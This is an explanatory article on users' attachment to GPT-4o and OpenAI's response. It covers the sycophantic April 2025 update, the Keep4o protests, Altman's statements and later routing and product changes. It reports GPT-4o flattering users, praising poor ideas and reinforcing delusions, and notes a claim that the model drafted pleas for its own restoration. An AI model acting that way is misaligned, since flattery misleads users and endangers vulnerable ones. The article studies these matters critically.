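# Users' emotional attachment to GPT-4o and Sam Altman's response

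## GPT-4o, its sycophantic update and its removal from ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a large language model, on 13 May 2024 and made it the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend, a partner or a therapist. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly about the attachment. The company retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. It is harder to say whether flattery explains the attachment, because that depends on what GPT-4o was like before and after the April update.

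### The model and its manner

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 451 days between GPT-4o's release and its replacement as ChatGPT's default model, a longer period than for any other default except the original. In *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI introduced the model, whose "o" stands for "omni", as a single neural network that handled text, images and sound together. Spoken conversations with ChatGPT had previously relied on three models in sequence, one to turn speech into text, one to compose a reply and one to read it aloud. The second model never received the speaker's tone, and the average wait was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o could answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation, and produce laughter and singing.

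GPT-4o's text and image functions came first, including for free users, and the new voice mode reached paying subscribers in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that before the voice mode's release, outside testers thanked the voice more often than they had thanked the text version, and that some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

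A team called Model Behavior shaped ChatGPT's writing style, and over several years changed its tone, in the reporters' words, from "a prudent robot to a warm, empathetic friend". Memory added to the effect by letting ChatGPT store key parts of a conversation and draw on them later, so returning users did not have to start over.

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. One in January 2025 made the model use more emoji, and one in March made it use slightly fewer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents that users nonetheless spoke of a single, irreplaceable persona. The name, general warmth and stored memories carried over between versions, which seems to have been enough for users to see them as the same persona.

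### The update of 25 April 2025

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a sycophantic model might praise a bad business plan because the user is fond of it. A model can be warm without being sycophantic if it criticises the plan kindly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on 2 May, is the fullest account of how the April update went wrong. To make a new version of GPT-4o, engineers tuned a base model on examples of good answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's signals scored such things as correctness, helpfulness,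 safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights it gave them shaped the model's behaviour.

The April version combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal seemed useful, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

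An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a weak short story and the model writes two answers. The candid one scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings. The flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the totals are:

- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
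- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two answers tie where 0.7*w* = 0.2, so the flattering answer wins once ratings carry more than about 29% of the weight. At 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, it loses by 0.64 to 0.72. The flattering answer can also win without any reduction in the main signal. If engineers leave that signal at full strength and add ratings at two-fifths of that strength, the answers tie at 0.96, and the flattering one wins if ratings are given any more weight. OpenAI did not give its real weights in the post-mortem, so the example illustrates the mechanism but not the size of its effect.

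OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. Results looked good in offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of test prompts, and in an A/B test, which compared the new version, given to a small share of users, with the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. However, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although a competitor, Anthropic, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update based on the user data and later said this was "the wrong call".

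OpenAI and some of its employees differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and the testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. But by the employees' account, OpenAI overrode a specific objection, which is worse than missing a vague one.

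OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One had asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) described a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off medication. As a quick remedy, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

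OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fortune quoted a comment making the same point more plainly, that a flattering answer probably wins a single side-by-side comparison but people hate flattery when it is everywhere. This fits the complaints, but it doesn't easily explain the daily return rates from the A/B test. The people who complained online were OpenAI's most vocal users, and others may have been content with the update.

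### How far sycophancy explains the attachment

The faulty version was in use for about five days, or about 1% of GPT-4o's time as the default. People who became attached to the model over months were therefore responding almost entirely to other versions. Those versions also showed some sycophancy, so it may still have contributed to the attachment.

Altman complained on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates, including the one of 27 March, had made the model sycophantic. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reported that users had been objecting to flattery since the March update. Also in March, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Because the March update came out near the end of the month, some of these emails were probably about an earlier version. User preferences had also influenced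 GPT-4o before March. OpenAI described an August 2024 update as one that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", but could not specify how its answers differed. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima reprinted, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to the March version because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding, and otherwise it only adjusted the system prompt. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the next model, OpenAI conceded that a system prompt has a more limited effect than further training. The latest GPT-4o still scored 0.145 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that succeeded it. In early tests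 on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so a good result on the company's own measure is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit, reached a similar conclusion. Another language model played a user who brought up conspiracy theories, manic ideas or pseudo-science in 20-turn conversations, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5, a category that covers sycophancy, escalation, the reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The graders agreed only moderately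 with each other, and the scenarios were extreme. The researchers also used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so the audit did not test how GPT-4o behaved towards a user it had months of notes on.

GPT-4o was therefore sycophantic for much longer than five days, but so were other models. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) put 3,027 personal questions to eight models and measured how far the answers protected the user's self-image, for instance by reassuring without criticizing or by accepting a doubtful premise. GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic, with an average score of 0.83 to 0.84, but five of the other seven models were level with it. On a second test, which used posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, GPT-4o sided with the writer in 36% of its free-form answers, slightly below the average of 40%. An earlier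 study cited in the paper found GPT-4o the least sycophantic of the models it compared when the question had a factual answer. If sycophancy alone produced attachment, users should also have mourned the Llama and Mistral models in the same group. The comparison is rough, because those models did not have ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, its memory or its voice, which are also the most obvious candidates for the rest of the explanation.

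There is direct evidence that sycophancy contributes to attachment. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues found that in three public datasets of human preferences, of the kind developers use for training, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and hedging than the rejected ones. These are reactions to brief exchanges, and wanting to return to a model is weaker than grieving its loss. Most plausibly, sycophancy made GPT-4o more pleasant to return to, and people then formed a bond through repeated use, which its memory and familiar tone helped sustain. The April update exposed the training pressure toward sycophancy, but it cannot have caused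 attachments that formed over months.

### Removal and restoration, 7 to 12 August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with a demonstration in which it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. It removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. When users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 answered. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. OpenAI made the change partly to replace a confusing menu of models, since GPT-5 automatically switched between a faster and a slower model for each message.

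Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguished users whose work routines had been disrupted from users who felt a personal loss. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth "that felt... human". Another user, whom Willison quoted, relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt the work. The automatic switch also failed for part of launch day, which Altman admitted made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The protests are poor evidence of what people missed, because the tone, the quality of the answers and the freedom to choose a model all changed on the same day.

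Altman gave way on 8 August and announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the basic paid plan. He said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. By 12 August the model was back in the menu by default for all paying users, while free users stayed with GPT-5. Altman also promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," and GPT-4o's users later held him to this.

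## Who became attached, and what they said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, traces the protests over GPT-4o's removal to two kinds of investment in the model. "Instrumental dependency" is reliance on the model for work or other tasks, which grows as a user learns how it behaves. "Relational attachment" is a bond with the model as a particular someone, expressed in talk of friendship, love or grief. Many users had both, and some had begun by using the model for work.

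### The forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

An AI companion is a chatbot that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sold it as one. Reddit's main community for people with such companions, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, had more than 27,000 members when MIT researchers collected 1,506 of its top-ranked posts. Posters named ChatGPT or OpenAI as their companion's platform in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, two services built for companionship. Replika's users have their own forum, so these figures don't show which service has the most companions overall.

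The researchers used an algorithm to sort the posts into six groups by similarity of meaning. Pictures of couples formed the largest group, with about 20% of posts, and about 17% dealt with model updates and loss. Language-model classifiers then labelled the posts for details such as how the relationship began and what good or harm the writer reported. These percentages are low because most posts did not mention any given subject. The share of members who had experienced something may be far higher than the share of posts that mentioned it.

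Only 16.7% of posts made clear how the relationship began. In 10.2% of all posts, the writer had not been looking for a companion, and in 6.5% the writer had, so about three in five of the relationships whose origins were clear were unplanned. These most commonly began with practical use of the chatbot. One member recalled several months of creative projects and problem-solving. Another had opened an account out of curiosity, started saying please and thank you, moved on to endearments and finally given the chatbot a name. Members had a motive to stress that they had not planned the romance, since this counters the stereotype that only desperate people have AI partners. But their accounts are plausible, because GPT-4o was the default model for a long time.

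Writers reported benefits more often than harms. They mentioned reduced loneliness in 12.2% of posts, support at any hour in 11.9% and better mental health in 6.2%. They described emotional dependency in 9.5% of posts, confusion about what was real in 4.6%, avoidance of human relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. The classifiers found a clear overall benefit to the writer's life in 25.4% of posts and a clear overall harm in 3.0%.

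The sample probably makes companionship look better than it is. Reddit gave the researchers access only to top-ranked posts, and the forum openly welcomes favourable accounts. People who had given up on a companion had little reason to stay. Although 71% of posts mentioned no harm, many of these were pictures or technical tips, where few people would mention it. The posts also do not establish that most members were single, because the researchers' figure of 72.1% combines single people with people who did not mention a partner.

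Some members experienced the removal of GPT-4o as a bereavement. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, and one member wrote of applying for 13-hour shifts to afford access. Others shared advice on moving a companion to a different model. They recommended keeping logs of important conversations, saving a description of the companion's style and retelling shared stories to the new model.

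### The first nine days of Keep4o

Keep4o, the user campaign to keep or restore GPT-4o, was named after a hashtag. Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of expression it contained, such as sharing one's private life with the model or getting more work done with it.

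They found relational attachment in 402 posts (27.1%) and instrumental dependency in 192 (13.0%). Both totals include the 93 posts (6.3%) that expressed both, so 501 posts (33.8%) expressed at least one. A further 110 posts received one of the ten codes but counted towards neither total, which suggests that the boundaries of the categories are slightly unclear. Even including these, most posts in the campaign expressed no personal reliance on the model, and many simply demanded it back.

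The two kinds of reliance appeared together more often than expected by chance. Of the 192 posts on instrumental dependency, 93, or nearly half, also expressed relational attachment. If the two were unrelated, about 52 (27.1%) would have. Some of the excess may come from longer posts, which have room for more kinds of expression. The overlap also fits the stories on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI about working relationships that became personal.

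People who used GPT-4o for work described the effort they had put into learning its quirks and finding prompts that suited it. One called the model "my partner in my creative business" and said its removal without notice was a huge blow. These users often found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable on complex tasks, and some disliked its manner. People who expressed relational attachment described comfort during depression and a presence that did not judge them. One, whose companion was named Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

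The percentages describe posts, and a few people wrote a large share of them. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, 28.1% of the total, and one of them wrote 79. More than half of the accounts posted only once. If the most prolific writers were also the most attached, the share of protesters with a strong bond was lower than 27%.

### Did the loss of choice turn grief into protest?

Lai also asked why private grievances had become a collective campaign. Psychologists use "reactance" to mean the tendency to resist when someone openly takes away a freedom. On this view, users might have accepted a new model more readily if OpenAI had kept the old one in the menu.

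To test the idea, Lai searched the posts for phrases about lost choice and graded each post from 0 to 3, with the highest grade for words such as "forced" and "imposed". Lai used separate lists of phrases to find protest about rights, consent and users' say in decisions, and protest expressed in terms of grief, friendship and betrayal. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. For grief language, the figures were 19.3% and 13.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lai concluded that the loss of choice had steered people towards claims about rights and had not simply intensified their grief.

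At the highest grade, rights-based protest jumped to 51.6%, but only 31 posts had that grade, and Lai treats the jump as suggestive. The main result depends on the same few posts. Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate counts:

| Posts | Number | With rights-based protest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of lost choice | 1,399 | 209 | 14.9% |
| Lost choice, without coercive wording | 52 | 7 | 13.5% |
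| Lost choice, with coercive wording | 31 | 16 | 51.6% |

People who mentioned lost choice without coercive wording were no more likely than anyone else to protest about rights, so the whole association comes from posts with words like "forced". Writing that a company forced a change on you is already close to complaining about rights, and Lai's category of rights-based protest itself includes talk of choice and consent. The phrase lists also missed many posts that human readers had marked as about lost choice. The finding on grief is no firmer, because the margin of error is wide enough to include a doubling of grief language. Loss of choice may well have driven the campaign, as many of the posts suggest when read individually, but this test adds little support.

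### Eight months of posts

Wu followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, through the model's retirement. The collection holds 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts per account. There were too many to read, so Wu defined each category and had GPT-4o mini classify the posts. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing a change to it. Each post could count towards at most two reasons.

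| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the model's responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of OpenAI's decisions | 29.2% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The relationship was the most common reason, but it appeared in only 14.6% of all classifiable posts, about half of Lai's 27.1% for relational attachment. Wu counted a bond only when the writer gave it as a reason, while Lai counted any expression of one. Wu's period also included months of argument over OpenAI's conduct, and the most common main theme was the company's response and whether users could trust it. Among people who cited personalised support and a history of working together, 62.7% also cited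 the relationship. This was the strongest link between any two reasons, and it again suggests that users did not separate work from affection.

Only 1,331 posts, or 2.3% of those that could be classified, were mainly about alternatives or ways of switching. Yet the lack of an equivalent was a common reason for keeping the model. Campaigners apparently rarely discussed alternatives because they did not accept that anything could replace GPT-4o. Looking only at posts under the hashtag exaggerates this, because users who moved happily to another chatbot had no reason to keep posting there. Wu also gave each post a single main theme, so the 2.3% excludes passing mentions of other models.

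A language model coded the posts, which adds another uncertainty. A large sample doesn't remove it, since a model that misreads one kind of post will probably misread it thousands of times. Wu checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts by comparing one person's labels with the majority verdict of five language models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for no more agreement than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.52 for personalised support to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative. That is good enough to trust the broad picture, but not to rank reasons two or three points apart. Wu has not yet checked the themes this way, so the 2.3% is provisional.

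Lai's study covered only English, so it may have understated attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. People posting in English more often joked, hurled insults or criticised how OpenAI managed the change. Naito attributes the gap to a sense of self in Japan that depends more on relationships, but the study did not test that explanation. With so few posts, the gap may partly reflect which users in each language commented first.

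### Why a new model felt like the loss of an individual

After the switch to GPT-5, users still had the same app and could reopen their old conversations. This made the change more disturbing for some of them. Lai cites a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Lai explains this as "platform-bound companionship", in which a companion's identity is tied so closely to one company's system that the user cannot imagine it elsewhere. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To this user, ChatGPT was just the place to reach Rui, and Rui existed only in GPT-4o.

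The idea builds on research by Jaime Banks into the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users believed their companion could be moved and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while others believed it was bound to the app and mourned its death. Lai argues that Keep4o's users mostly held the second view. If the companion is the model, switching to a competitor cannot save it, and users can only press OpenAI to bring the model back. That would explain why so few posts discussed alternatives.

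Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, however, used their logs and saved descriptions to carry a companion over to GPT-5 and felt that it had survived. Others tried this and felt they were talking to a stranger. Users' sense of having lost an individual seems to have depended partly on whether they identified the companion with the model's manner or with the history and instructions they could take with them. It also depended on how much changed at once, since GPT-5, unlike the updates to GPT-4o, brought a new name as well as a new manner.

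*Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026), describes research at Harvard in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 posts on Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update, in February 2023, abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and some users took this as a romantic rejection. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum after GPT-5's release. On both forums, users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Replika's users still had the same app, so a change in its behaviour was evidently enough to make a familiar companion seem absent.

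Unlike a collection of campaign posts, this design includes a baseline and people who never used the hashtag. GPT-5's launch had other problems, so not all of the rise in negative posts about ChatGPT was grief, but posts that expressed sadness or anger over a loss also increased. Among posts about the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautioned that these are patterns of language and not clinical assessments.

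### Campaigners and ordinary users

None of these collections can show how common attachment to GPT-4o was. Users who preferred GPT-5 or barely noticed the switch had no reason to post under #keep4o. People who did post were trying to persuade OpenAI in public, which gave them a reason to use strong language even when their feelings were sincere. But a small number of public posts does not mean that few people were attached, since many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI hid their relationships from family and friends.

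*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters, such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Both can be true, because someone who asks for advice once a month counts fully in the poll but contributes very few messages. Neither figure measures attachment. A person can ask a chatbot about a divorce without becoming attached to it, and someone who grew fond of GPT-4o over months of work on a novel would appear in the data as a user who wanted help with writing.

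Researchers also disagree about what to call the bond. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) says that users who lose a companion report grief comparable to the loss of a human being. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies on bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the connections could be personally meaningful, but found that the studies did not show attachment in the psychological sense. The posts about GPT-4o cannot settle the matter, because the researchers who collected them did not follow individual users over time. It is also unknown how many of the people who wrote of grief in August 2025 still felt it a few months later.

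## What Altman argued and what OpenAI did

Altman responded to the protests in a long post on X on 10 August 2025 (11 August in some time zones), three days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. He described the post as his current thinking and "not yet an official OpenAI position", but he proposed a way to tell good reliance on ChatGPT from bad, which can be used to judge what OpenAI did next.

### The post of 10 August

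Kellogg's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* reproduces almost all of Altman's text. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, but he gave no evidence for the comparison. He also wrote that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment closely for about a year. Yet a few days later, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, he told reporters that the company had expected nearly everyone to welcome the upgrade and had not considered users' bonds with GPT-4o. Perhaps the people who tracked attachment had little say in the launch.

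Altman admitted that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that users "depended on in their workflows". His admission covered reliance on the models as tools, and he did not say that OpenAI had wronged people by ending a relationship.

Altman wrote that an AI should not reinforce the delusions of users in a fragile mental state. Most people can tell reality from fiction or role-play, he said, but "a small percentage cannot". He thought it fairly clear what to do in such extreme cases and worried more about subtle ones. For the subtle ones, his general rule was to "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes include pushing back to make sure users were getting what they really wanted.

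The rule and its qualification can conflict. If an adult asks for constant reassurance and a company withholds it because the user "really" wants something else, the company is overruling the user's stated preference. A chatbot that disagrees still leaves the decision to the user. Altman did not say whether pushing back could go further than disagreement.

Altman's test for reliance on ChatGPT doesn't depend on how much people use it. Even heavy use is fine if people get good advice, move toward their own goals and grow more satisfied with life over the years. Any amount of use is bad if they think they feel better after talking but are "unknowingly nudged away" from their longer-term well-being, however they define it, or if they want to use ChatGPT less and feel unable to.

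Altman was optimistic because OpenAI could measure its effects better than earlier technology companies could. For example, ChatGPT could ask users how they were doing with their short-term and long-term goals. This would work for people who want to cut down and can't, since they know they have a problem. It would work poorly for people whom ChatGPT is harming without their knowledge, because they will give the same cheerful answer as someone who is thriving.

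Asking users about their goals would catch some of these cases. Suppose a user says in January that she wants to see her friends more often. If ChatGPT asks in June whether she has, she can answer with a fact about her life, which is more reliable than a report of her mood. But by June she may have stopped wanting to see them because ChatGPT is easier company. She would then be doing well by her new definition of well-being. Someone has to decide whether her January goals or her June goals count, because asking her again cannot settle it.

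Attached users who fear losing the model also have a reason to answer favourably. Kellogg's thread includes a post by an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon. He had received many pleas to bring back GPT-4o and thought GPT-4o had clearly written a lot of them. If he was right, OpenAI could not assume that users had written their reports themselves.

### Other statements and the charge of hypocrisy

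Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users’ attachment* quotes an August 2025 interview with Cleo Abram in which Altman was glad that ChatGPT had become "less of a yes man". But he found it heartbreaking that users asked for the old behaviour back because nobody, not even a parent, had ever encouraged them. Some told him they understood why it was bad for other people's mental health but said it had been great for theirs. They may have been right, but his test is hardest to apply to these reports, because a user who was unknowingly worse off could write the same thing.

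Altman also worried about young people who said they could not make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. He said that living the way an AI directs "feels bad and dangerous". His test does not cover this worry, since someone who always followed ChatGPT's advice might still grow more satisfied over the years.

At the dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so 1% would have been 7 million people, and even 0.1% would have been 700,000. The reports of the dinner do not explain how he arrived at the figure or what he counted as unhealthy. When Platformer asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he replied "not an ounce".

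Some critics thought Altman was profiting from the problem he deplored. In TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, John-Anthony Disotto accused him of "preaching from the rafters while benefiting from the chaos". OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for people who paid at least $20 a month. Altman came closest to replying at the dinner, though he spoke about OpenAI's intentions and didn't address the critics' point about its incentives. He said that other companies built "Japanese anime sex bots" because they could see that it worked, and that OpenAI would not. It would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wished, but not to the point where fragile users "get exploited accidentally".

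In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and barred it from suggesting that it had personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026) renewed the charge in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, concluding that the company knew how to make its chatbot less harmful and left the harmful features on for adults because they were profitable. The conclusion goes too far, because a restriction that suits a 13-year-old may unduly limit an adult, and Altman's principle of treating adults as adults is a reason other than profit for leaving the features on. But the teen version shows that OpenAI can choose whether ChatGPT talks as if it cared for someone.

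By October 2026, Vanity Fair's editor had asked Altman about suicide and chatbots. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports his answer that OpenAI relied on expert opinion as much as it could, but that "experts also aren't sure what to do". Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT before her death by suicide, replied that researchers had been clear that they needed access to conversations. Altman had declined to release the conversations of dead users without their consent. Privacy is a serious reason for refusing, but the refusal leaves OpenAI as almost the only judge of its own effects. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company continued to strengthen its safeguards with help from clinicians.

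### Routing, from September 2025

OpenAI's first major step after the post concerned users in distress. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model instead of the model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

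In late September, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for "sensitive and emotional topics". He wrote that it worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

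"Sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by Lex, presents a user's own tests of the system. According to The Decoder's summary, the system often sent even harmless emotional messages to a stricter model, along with questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Someone who asked a companion how it felt about being replaced could therefore get an answer from a different model.

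Some unwanted switches are unavoidable when distress is rare. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of every million messages showed real distress, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would switch 900 messages correctly and 9,990 by mistake. About eleven in twelve switches would be false alarms. A company that most wants to avoid missing anyone may accept that, but a user who was only complaining about work will see the replies change tone mid-conversation.

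Paying users objected most to losing control over which model answered them. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, found that they could not turn routing off, and quoted one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". OpenAI later displayed a "Used GPT-5" note under some replies, according to text quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. The note made the switch visible but did not let users refuse it.

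Users were still complaining in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Users reported that venting about work, mild romantic language and violence in Dungeons & Dragons games had triggered a switch to another model. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on a stable model to organise their thoughts. OpenAI answered few of the questions and promised to work on the feedback. The forum attracts unusually engaged users, and most ChatGPT users never choose a model, so the thread shows how routing affected a minority who cared a great deal about which model they had.

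Routing is consistent with Altman's concern for people who are losing touch with reality, but less consistent with his promise to treat adults as adults. He had written about pushing back on users, which GPT-4o could have done by disagreeing with them. Instead, OpenAI switched users from the model they had chosen to another one, and at first did not tell them when it did.

### Warmer successors and the adult version

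OpenAI also tried to make its newer models more likeable. It adjusted GPT-5's tone soon after the launch, and it says feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could choose a style such as "Friendly" and set how warm and enthusiastic the model was. These changes were a reasonable response to people who missed GPT-4o's manner, but they offered little to those who regarded GPT-4o as an individual. Many campaigners also found the new models cold.

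OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-4o, on 12 November 2025 and withdrew it from ChatGPT about four months later, on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-4o had been the default for far longer. Users who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 had to move it again.

In October 2025, Altman announced a plan to relax ChatGPT's limits for adults. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), a partisan but detailed chronology from the #keep4o movement, dates the announcement to 14 October. According to the release, Altman attributed the earlier restrictions to caution about mental health and said that OpenAI could now "safely relax" them in most cases. He promised a more customisable personality and, for December, an "adult mode" that would allow erotica. Two months earlier, he had cited sex bots as an example of something OpenAI would not build.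 Erotic text on request and a character designed to seduce are different products, but both depend on people wanting intimacy from a chatbot.

OpenAI did not release the adult mode in December. Members of its advisory council on well-being had warned that the feature could encourage emotional overdependence and compulsive use, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. In January 2026 OpenAI said it was still making progress and had introduced software to identify users under 18 in most markets. In March it shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding,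 according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

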